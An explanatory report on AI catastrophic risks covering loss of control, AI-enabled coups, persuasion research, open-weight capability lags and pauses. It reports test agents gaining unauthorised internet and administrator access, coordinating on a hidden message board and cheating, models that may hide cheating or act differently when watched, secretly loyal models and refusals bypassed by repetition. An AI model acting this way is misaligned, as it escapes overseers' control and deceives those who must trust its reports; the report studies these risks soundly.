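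A takeover could also follow years of apparently successful use. Firms, ministries and armies would give AI more responsibility because it worked well, and each decision might look sensible. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that systems which seek influence could behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. A war or natural disaster might then cause many systems at once to fail or turn against people, when society was least able to manage without them.

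| | Soon after development | After gradual deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An AI company's own computers | Firms, public services and armed forces |
| Source of AI's power | Control of computing power and later models | Responsibilities that people have handed over |
| Likely timing | Months to a few years after AI can do most AI research | Years or decades after wide adoption begins |
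| Possible warning signs | Few, if the agents hide well | Many small failures that may seem unrelated |
| Best time to act | Before the company relies on AI to monitor AI | While people can still run essential services without it |

The early path is mostly a step risk, so extra preparation before the first very capable systems arrive could reduce it. The gradual path is closer to a state risk, because each additional year of dependence adds to the chance that the systems will fail together. A slowdown helps on this path only if people use the time to maintain manual skills and backup systems.

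### Warning and correction

Some people expect early incidents to make AI safer, much as investigations of plane crashes have made flying safer. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the response over the following months gives some support to the expectation that incidents improve safety. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own incidents, and OpenAI's further checks uncovered the Medicare case. OpenAI also restricted its agents' internet access, increased its monitoring and paused some training.

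However, OpenAI had already received several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The technical report gives the dates:

- On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the tests, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
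- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and were online again. The repair had removed the first board, but the models still had the habits that training had reinforced. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A model that has learned to cheat may use a different method next time, and training that punishes only visible cheating may teach it to hide its cheating.

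Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this clear. The agents put little effort into deceiving people, and she expects that future groups of agents could hide their actions better or that companies could play incidents down. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data. This would help keep companies from playing incidents down, but outsiders can investigate only the incidents that someone has noticed.

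### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect people to have much more time. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes could kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people can control AI only if they are as intelligent as it is. Engineers can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone trusted it with great power, so its faults should appear early. They regard deception by AI as a problem that engineers can study and reduce.

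OpenAI's findings partly support them. In a test designed after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A separate system that reviews agents' actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but all three incidents in the table occurred in developers' tests rather than in ordinary use. OpenAI also now recommends remedies much like those in the essay, such as minimal permissions and several independent layers of security.

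Slow adoption offers less protection inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but a developer can use its latest model the day training ends. The early path to a takeover therefore requires only one fast adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on the gradual path, because hospitals and armies can learn from one another's mistakes before they hand over more work. Their argument could still fail if a system behaves well in every trial and causes harm only when it has enough power. Competition could also lead organisations to skip trials, as Brundage fears.

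### Do weak systems predict strong ones?

Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it found its target was real, although later than Anthropic would have liked. This pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic warns that the models faced different situations and that three isolated incidents are not a controlled experiment.

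OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its models' methods of cheating have become more complex as the models have become more capable. Both findings can be true, because better models may be better at recognising what people want and also better at getting around obstacles when training has rewarded them for doing so.

Harmful behaviour in a weak system shows that the training method can produce such behaviour. Good behaviour is less informative. A weak system may leave people in charge because it has learned to respect their decisions or because it has no realistic alternative, and a test cannot easily distinguish the two. A stronger system may also be better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 mistook reality for a test, and a model that could tell them apart could behave well when developers were watching and harmfully when they were not.

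Rare behaviour matters more as companies run more agents. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs included intrusions, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43. The rate does not apply directly to ordinary use, which has more safeguards than these tests. A test of a few hundred runs would probably miss behaviour this rare. Testing agents one at a time would also miss what happened on OpenAI's message board, where agents took up goals from other agents. The incidents are therefore better evidence about which kinds of failure to look for than about how often stronger systems will fail.

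### Could AI make later AI safer?

AI that automates research could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It could search for hidden faults, design better tests and monitor other systems at a scale people cannot match. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, and says the work took hours instead of days.

AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up the development of more powerful systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers need five years to make the next generation of AI safe, but developers will complete that generation in two. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety work takes six months and the new generation arrives in 2.4 months, which is still too soon. Safety research would have to speed up 2.5 times as much as development to finish in time. But the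 delay needed to close the gap falls from three years to 3.6 months, which competing companies and governments may find much easier to accept.

This calculation assumes that people can tell whether the safety research is right. They can check a reported software flaw by reproducing it, but they have no equally simple test for a claim that a new model has good intentions. If the AI doing the research is unreliable, it may pass its faults on to its successors, and a deceptive one could do so deliberately. Bengio therefore wants much more investment in methods that stay reliable as AI improves, and he wants results before laboratories reach AGI.

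If such methods are developed in time, the annual risk of losing control could peak around when the first systems capable of taking over are built, then fall as AI helps make its successors safer. Otherwise, the risk could continue for as long as people depend on systems whose intentions they cannot check.

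## Political manipulation and seizure of power

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still endanger a country's political order if the owner wants to mislead voters or rule without their consent. With present AI, the main worry is influence campaigns that persuade more people at lower cost or leave them unsure whom to trust. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might take power without persuading many people.

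### Fearon on subversion

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects individuals, groups and states to use AGI for propaganda, and thinks this would speed up a trend that social media has already begun. In the more democratic countries, he writes, social media has mainly produced dozens of self-contained versions of social and scientific reality and growing doubt that anyone can be trusted. AGI might make disinformation more virulent. Fearon considers more scepticism and division likelier than AGI quickly bringing huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He calls that idea "fanciful", though nobody could do much about it if it happened.

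Division would itself be harmful because many benefits of AGI, and many defences against it, require large numbers of people to act together. Fearon argues that subversion undermines the social and political conditions for this. For example, detecting an epidemic early helps little if half the population thinks the government's warning is a lie. Fearon also expects international cooperation against subversion to be even harder than cooperation against biological weapons.

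### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

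The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had advanced through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control chat.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
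| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

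The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which matters most. But across all groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

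Earlier research also suggests that AI persuades mainly through information. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Findings on messages tailored to the individual conflict, with one study reporting a significant advantage and another only small effects. There is therefore less support for the familiar fear of propaganda fitted to each voter's psychology than for the possibility that AI persuades voters because it can always supply more information.

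Talking to an AI also led people to give more to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

### From the experiment to an election

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

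The participants were paid volunteers, whereas a real campaign would also have to get people to talk to its AI. They were also talking to strangers by text, and friends or doctors may be more persuasive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign in a country with ten million voters gets 2% of them to talk to its AI, and that 3% of those switch from the rival candidate to its own. The campaign gains 6,000 votes and the rival loses 6,000, which changes the lead by 0.12 percentage points. If the campaign reached half of all voters, the change would be three points. The rival could also use AI, which would cancel out some of the effect.

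Companies that run popular chatbots have an advantage in reach because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could favor one side of a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to them. They also suggest that cheap advocacy could help small charities compete with richer rivals, and that people might end up better informed if the claims were accurate, though accuracy varied widely between models in the experiments.

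These results support Fearon's doubts about near-total persuasion. A 13-point shift that shrinks to two points within months falls far short of putting a whole country "on the same page", although newer models may do better and nobody has yet tested the effect of many conversations over several years. His prediction of growing distrust remains untested, because each participant heard from one persuader at a time and the researchers did not study trust in institutions. That prediction also assumes that many persuaders will compete. A government that allowed only one chatbot might get conformity instead, but censorship would be as much the cause as the chatbot's skill.

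Martin's assessment of likelihood and severity in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* is similar. Martin rates social decay, including the loss of shared truth, as highly plausible but less likely to end in an existential catastrophe. Stable totalitarianism is rated low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and Martin considers a marginal rise in authoritarianism more likely. The risk from persuasion tools is especially uncertain because their effects are so hard to analyse. Martin acknowledges that the ratings rest on intuition.

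### Why rulers have needed other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described the more severe danger in their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson explains the reasoning in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He begins with how people seize power without AI.

In a military coup, the plotters have to convince the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and when nobody opposes them, other soldiers take the claim as confirmed. A tenth of an army can succeed even if most of the others would prefer the old government, because none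 of them knows how many colleagues feel the same.

An executive coup is slower than a military coup. A leader who already holds office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until no checks on their power remain. Venezuela, for example, was once a healthy democracy but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Davidson notes that established democracies have been fairly safe from military coups but look less safe from executive coups.

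Seizing power depends on people who could refuse to help. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president who ordered them to help overthrow the constitution would probably get little support. Even a successful coup can fail later. In Ghana, a military regime gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society, because the country could not function well without its people's cooperation.

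Officials and soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing to carry out orders, but AI labour could remove this check. A ruler who could not find enough officials willing to run an oppressive surveillance system could have AI run it, and robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson thinks programming military robots to follow the head of state's instructions might be entirely legal under current law.

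The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing and warning the authorities, independently of the others. If a plot needs 100 people, the chance that none of them does this is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it needs five, the chance is 77%. Real soldiers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together, which is one reason coups can collapse within hours. Identical copies of an AI model are even more likely to act alike, so if one will obey an illegal order, a thousand probably will too.

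### Three routes and the automation they need

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways in which leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials could use AI to take control.

| Route | What the plotters have | Automation needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to an institution's leaders | AI that openly obeys the person at the top | Machines do much of the work of soldiers, police or officials | Legislators can see the arrangement and forbid it |
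| Hidden loyalty | AI that appears to serve the institution but secretly serves someone else | Also extensive, though only some of the machines need to be disloyal | Inspectors may find the hidden instructions |
| Exclusive access | Much stronger AI than anyone else has | AI does expert work in strategy, hacking and weapons design, while the army can still be mostly human | The plotters must turn this advantage into control before others catch up |

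The first route resembles an ordinary executive coup, except that it relies on machines that are more obedient than human staff. It becomes dangerous only when the machines are numerous and capable enough to control a country against the wishes of its human soldiers and officials. If robots could guard buildings but needed human mechanics and suppliers to operate, those people could still refuse to keep them running.

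To plant a hidden loyalty, someone needs access to the training of a model that the armed forces or the government will later use. Davidson estimates that a coup could succeed if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A minority of human soldiers can carry out a coup in the same way, but the plotters would not need to recruit the AI systems one by one. The loyalty would have to stay hidden through every test and update, possibly for years.

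Exclusive access to the best AI could become a danger first, because it does not depend on an automated army. During a struggle between a president and the courts, for example, the president's side might use the best AI to plan each legal and political move while denying its opponents anything comparable. But leads have been short so far. Mythos Preview led in cyberattacks for only about a month. The public may not see the whole gap, since companies also have models they never release, such as the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

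Power could also become concentrated without any of these plots. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that a small elite might gradually gain control over the world's political and economic decisions. AI would replace workers, including the journalists, judges and civil servants who normally keep the powerful in check. Almost everyone would lose, including many who are now rich or influential, so one would expect broad resistance. That resistance could still come too late, because checks and balances developed over centuries, while AI might change who holds power within a few years.

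### A coup today and a coup in an automated state

| | Today | In a largely automated state |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | A determined minority of the armed forces, then officials and workers to keep the country running | Perhaps a handful who control the machines' instructions, plus anyone the machines still depend on |
| Warning signs | Secret meetings, troop movements, purges of judges and generals | Changes to permissions, training data or supply contracts, which few people would see |
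| Chances of reversal | Soldiers can change sides, and strikes can make the country ungovernable | Poor if machines keep obeying and can replace strikers, better if other institutions control separate systems |

The most important difference after transformative AI is that a seizure of power could be much harder to reverse. Today, a regime that loses the army usually loses power, and even a loyal army cannot run hospitals and factories alone. A regime with automated forces and an automated economy could survive without public support for as long as the machines worked, so its rule might be nearly permanent. But the ruler would still depend on the engineers who maintain the software, and they could make it secretly loyal to themselves and use it to stage another coup.

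This argument concerns technology that does not yet exist, and its weakest point may be the pace of adoption. Fearon's point that new weapons take time to deploy applies here too. Replacing most of an army would probably take many years, during which a legislature could set rules for each purchase. This objection is strong against the first two routes but weaker against exclusive access. It also assumes that the legislature stays independent. An executive coup can also take years, and a leader who distrusts human soldiers has an extra reason to automate quickly.

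### Safeguards and their gaps

The most direct safeguard is to have AI systems in government and the armed forces obey the law instead of a person. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and developers could train a military AI to do the same. This protects better against a sudden, plainly illegal coup than against an executive coup, since a leader who has packed the legislature can change the law the systems obey.

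If a law-abiding system refuses an order and then does nothing, it may give a disloyal minority the passive majority that Davidson describes. A system ordered to defend the constitution would be a better obstacle, but it would have to judge which side was lawful when both claimed to be. Such orders would also give AI the authority to use force against its own commanders, which a faulty or power-seeking system could misuse.

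Buying from several competing suppliers has a similar weakness. Suppose each supplier's models have an independent 10% chance of containing a hidden loyalty that someone has planted. If one company equips the whole army, there is a 10% chance that the whole army is compromised. With three equal suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one-third of the army is compromised rises to 27%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the other two-thirds would notice and respond. Human commanders who can disconnect each supplier's machines separately would help, as would models that monitor one another.

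Inspectors could search a model for hidden loyalties before the armed forces use it and after every update. Engineers can run an AI commander through a thousand simulated coups and study every order it gives, which nobody could do with a human general. A model that recognises the tests could still hide its loyalties and pass, so inspectors would also need to examine how the company trained it and who had access to it.

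AI could also strengthen ordinary oversight by comparing budgets with contracts, flagging unusual changes to the permissions of military software, or helping a small parliamentary committee read material that would once have required hundreds of staff. Hadshar favours better AI tools for making sense of the world, and wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems. This would weaken the exclusive-access route in particular, because courts and legislatures could plan as effectively as the executive. It would be less useful against a ruler who already had a loyal robot army, so these branches would need access before the military was automated.

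### Wide access and concentrated power

Some of these safeguards conflict with measures against other dangers. Restricting the strongest models to a few companies makes it harder for criminals to attack software and for small groups to build biological weapons. But it also gives those companies, and any government that can command them, abilities that nobody else can match. Publishing the models would remove that advantage but would also let anyone misuse them.

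Surveillance presents the same problem. Martin describes a scenario in which governments introduce monitoring because they need it to stop terrorists who have dangerous AI, then extend it until it supports a totalitarian state. Martin concludes that many of the risks call for measures that seem to contradict one another.

Giving access to institutions instead of individuals would remove part of the conflict between preventing a monopoly on AI and preventing its misuse. A dangerous model could be available to courts, opposition parties in the legislature, independent auditors and several competing companies, but not to the public. Twenty such institutions might be enough to prevent a monopoly, and protecting them from theft is far easier than supervising millions of users. They would need equal access to the abilities that matter in a struggle for power, such as planning and cyberattack detection,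 but few would need detailed help with virology.

Someone would still have to choose the twenty, and a government that could withdraw access from its critics would have another means of control. A fixed legal right to access would make this control harder to abuse. An expiry date on each restriction would also help, because the government would then have to justify the restriction again or let the model spread. For biological abilities, though, a restriction might expire before there are vaccines and filters to make wider access safe.

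## What makes the danger peak earlier or later

A restriction on a dangerous model works only until another developer publishes a similar one. When a danger peaks depends partly on how long that takes, how fast AI research moves, and how much societies spend on safety. The table compares the seven dangers. Nobody has measured when they peak, so the peaks shown are judgements based on the evidence for each.

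| Danger | Main actor | What raises the risk | What lowers it | Likely peak | Can people reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War through miscalculation | Rival states | Secrecy, automated responses, haste | Visible progress, human decisions, incident channels | Before AGI and during the transition | A minor clash yes, a nuclear war no |
| Preventive attack | A state that fears falling behind, or a leader protecting its monopoly | Belief that a decisive breakthrough is near | Resilient industry, reassurance, gradual progress | From shortly before a breakthrough until its wide use | Damage to data centres yes, a general war no |
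| Failure of nuclear deterrence | Nuclear powers | A long one-sided lead, faster launch procedures | Hidden and dispersed weapons, time to check alarms | While states adjust, or after AGI if one gets years ahead | No |
| Cyberattack | Criminals and states | Cheap attacks, slow installation of patches | Repairs before release, fast updates | Before and early in the transition | Usually |
| Biological attack | Small groups and states | Easier laboratory work, new designs | Early detection, clean air, vaccines, checks on orders | Known pathogens before or during the transition, novel ones possibly later | An epidemic can end, but extinction is permanent |
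| Loss of control | AI systems | Power that grows faster than reliability, dependence on AI | Reliable alignment methods, independent checks | Around the first systems able to take over, or later through dependence | So far yes, after a takeover probably not |
| Seizure of power | Heads of state, officers, company leaders | Machines that replace soldiers and officials, exclusive access | Law-abiding systems, access for several institutions | After wide automation, though exclusive access could matter sooner | Poor chances in an automated state |

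Dangers that need little more than software and human fear peak early, while those that depend on things that take years to build, such as robot armies or a long lead in weapons, peak later. This order could change if AI research speeds up sharply or defenders prepare well.

### How long a dangerous ability stays rare

Training the best model becomes more expensive over time, but matching a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), concludes that governments can track the few developers at the frontier but cannot keep a particular ability scarce for long. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium over time. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

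Toner therefore wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a few frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train power company staff, stockpile masks or plan for recovery, and much of this work does not require AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They urged societies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

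Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes nearly the same interval. He expects an "intermediate period" in which only the most capable AI systems make a major difference to malicious actors, and he proposes standards to prolong it. Developers of open models would have to assess carefully how much a model adds to what attackers already have. For closed models, one possible rule is that extracting a dangerous ability from the model must cost more than obtaining it another way.

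Model theft could end this buffer period early. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. If a thief published a stolen model, the buffer would end that day for everything the model could do.

### Estimates of the buffer

Researchers can estimate the buffer by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. The research group Epoch AI compares them using an index that combines many tests of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute compared them on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on the subject.

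| Estimate | Period or model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

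The general lag has therefore grown slightly, while AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of AISI's latest range, but the two groups use different tests, so the difference does not show that the lag is growing again.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared each day's best open model with the best closed model at earlier dates. The lag is four months if the open model counts as caught up when it is not significantly worse, and six months if it has to score strictly higher. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks that test single skills and almost seven months on simulated attacks with many steps, though it treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

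The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus on improving public scores. It also notes that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight.

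Two evaluations from 2026 also found a large gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

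When an open model does catch up, attackers also get weaker safeguards and a lower price. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request got around the refusal. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50, so a criminal with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

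### A twelve-month defence and a five-month buffer

Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable systems and the buffer lasts five months. If they start when the first frontier model shows the dangerous ability, attackers will have it for seven months before the last hospital finishes. If hospitals finish at a steady rate, about 42% (5/12) will be safe when the buffer ends. This helps a great deal if attackers strike at random, but less if they search for hospitals still exposed.

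Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the release of open models, and researchers can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it. In this example, a forecast four months ahead and a three-month delay would close the gap, because 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from the models of that time, so her warning may have come early. Early warnings are useful because they let defenders start work that takes years, but a long series of them might lead governments to ignore a correct one.

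New dangers may also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If a new danger appears every four months and defenders need seven months to deal with each, at least one will always be unresolved from the fifth month onwards. Toner says she does not like society's chances if several new threats, economic disruption and possible loss of control all come within a few years.

Defenders are already using the buffer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a sharp rise in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos arrived, which suggests that AI was finding them in large numbers. But disclosing a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes in the source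 code but had not yet sent them to users, so even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. The same model is therefore less useful to the hospital than to the gang, unless someone else, such as the hospital's software supplier, can do most of the defensive work.

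A long buffer gives hospitals more time, but it also gives anyone planning to take power within a country more time with exclusive access to the model, unless courts, legislatures and auditors can use it too.

Toner does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI that acts on its own. People have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The first system able to take over would be at the frontier, so the danger could begin before anyone else had a copy.

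### Faster research and slow institutions

AI that automates AI research could shorten the buffer. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve software, leading to more capable systems that make further improvements. Limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow this loop, but they consider at least some acceleration plausible.

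The same automation could speed up defensive research. Whether defenders gain overall depends on how much of their work is research and how much is construction, training or legislation. Suppose AI makes research s times as fast, shortens the buffer by the same factor, and does not speed up institutional work at all. The time for which attackers have an ability before the defence is ready is then

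gap = institutional time + (research time − buffer) / s

Both defences in the following table take 12 months at today's speed, and the buffer is again five months. The figures are invented.

| Defence | Research | Institutional work | Gap today | Gap at twice the speed | Gap at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly research | 10 months | 2 months | 7 months | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |
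| Mostly institutional | 4 months | 8 months | 7 months | 7.5 months | 7.9 months |

Speeding up research shortens the gap only if the research takes longer than the buffer. As research becomes faster, the gap approaches the institutional time, which is two months in the first row and eight in the second. Finding software flaws is mostly research, so cyber defence may resemble the first row. Installing air filters and building vaccine factories resemble the second.

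Even in the first row, annual risk could rise while cumulative risk falls. At ten times the speed, each dangerous ability leaves a gap about a third as long as before, but ten times as many new abilities appear each year, so on average about 3.6 times as many gaps are open at once. If risk is proportional to the number of open gaps, each year is more dangerous, but the total risk across the whole series of abilities is lower. In the second row, both measures rise.

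Defensive research may not speed up as much as other research, though Chan and colleagues give an example in each direction. AI might learn to forecast attacks before it can help much with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would leave defenders better prepared for each new danger. But safety research may be harder to automate because success is difficult to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. Faster progress could also push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or unenforceable, although it might equally persuade them to act sooner.

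A developer also has to supervise its own automated research. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents make 250 important changes to a company's code each week and staff can check 200, leaving 50 unchecked. If the agents' output grows tenfold and better tools double the number that staff can check, 2,100 changes go unchecked each week, and the unchecked share rises from 20% to 84%. If the agents made fewer mistakes than people, fewer of those unchecked changes would be dangerous, but each decision might also matter more.

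Automation could also help with oversight. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. But researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors.

Chan and colleagues propose ways of measuring these effects. Companies could compare how much AI speeds up safety research and other research, record AI's attempts to subvert its instructions, and track which important decisions they leave to it. They could also re-examine past work to see how many errors their reviewers missed. If companies let AI make more important decisions while its work became more faulty, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. Until companies publish such data, claims about whether automation helps attackers or defenders more are mostly guesses.

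### What a pause can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026. A pause gives a developer time to repair a known fault, and OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack. But an earlier two-day interruption of its testing did not keep the agents offline for long, because the models kept the habits they had learned in training. The length of a pause therefore matters less than whether the developer finds the cause of the problem.

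A pause by one company does much less for the hospitals in the earlier example. If the company pauses for a month before completing a model with a new ability, the buffer starts a month later but isn't necessarily longer. Hospitals gain time only if the company tells them what is coming and they start work at once, and even then the month closes only one-seventh of the gap. If the company has already released the model, pausing work on the next one doesn't change this buffer.

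Competitors may keep working during the pause and could reach the same ability first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But some of them may depend on the leader. The Decoder's report suggests that Kimi K3's results may be partly due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. If open developers rely on this method, they would have less to copy while the leading companies paused.

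A joint pause would avoid some of these problems, but each participant would want to know that the others were complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can provide this assurance. Military and civilian AI are often so similar that inspectors would have to look deeply into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

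Such a cartel could make military deployments easier to observe, but it would not by itself reveal a secret training run. Brundage hopes that hardware could eventually confirm facts about a model without disclosing its design. Governments would need to develop and test this hardware before a crisis, because starting a pause without verification gives each side a reason to suspect the other.

### Growth and spending on safety

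Economists have a more general argument for moving quickly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2020) models a society whose technology makes it richer but also gives it new ways to destroy itself. The society can spend its output on consumption or on safety. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed the argument further in a 2024 paper of the same title.

In the model, risk first rises because technology becomes more dangerous while people still want to consume most of their output. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend a larger share of output on safety, and risk eventually falls.

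In a simplified version of the model, let A be the level of technology and x the share of output that people consume. Consumption is A × x, and the annual risk is 0.1% × A × x². The values of x are invented, whereas in the full model they follow from people's preferences.

| Technology (A) | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 0.32% |
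| 16 | 50% | 8 | 0.40% |
| 64 | 15% | 9.6 | 0.14% |
| 256 | 5% | 12.8 | 0.06% |

Consumption rises in every row, but risk peaks in the third. Risk falls after that only because safety spending is effective enough. If the formula had x instead of x², risk would be proportional to consumption and would keep rising as people became richer. The fall also requires people to spend heavily on safety, reaching 95% of their output in the last row.

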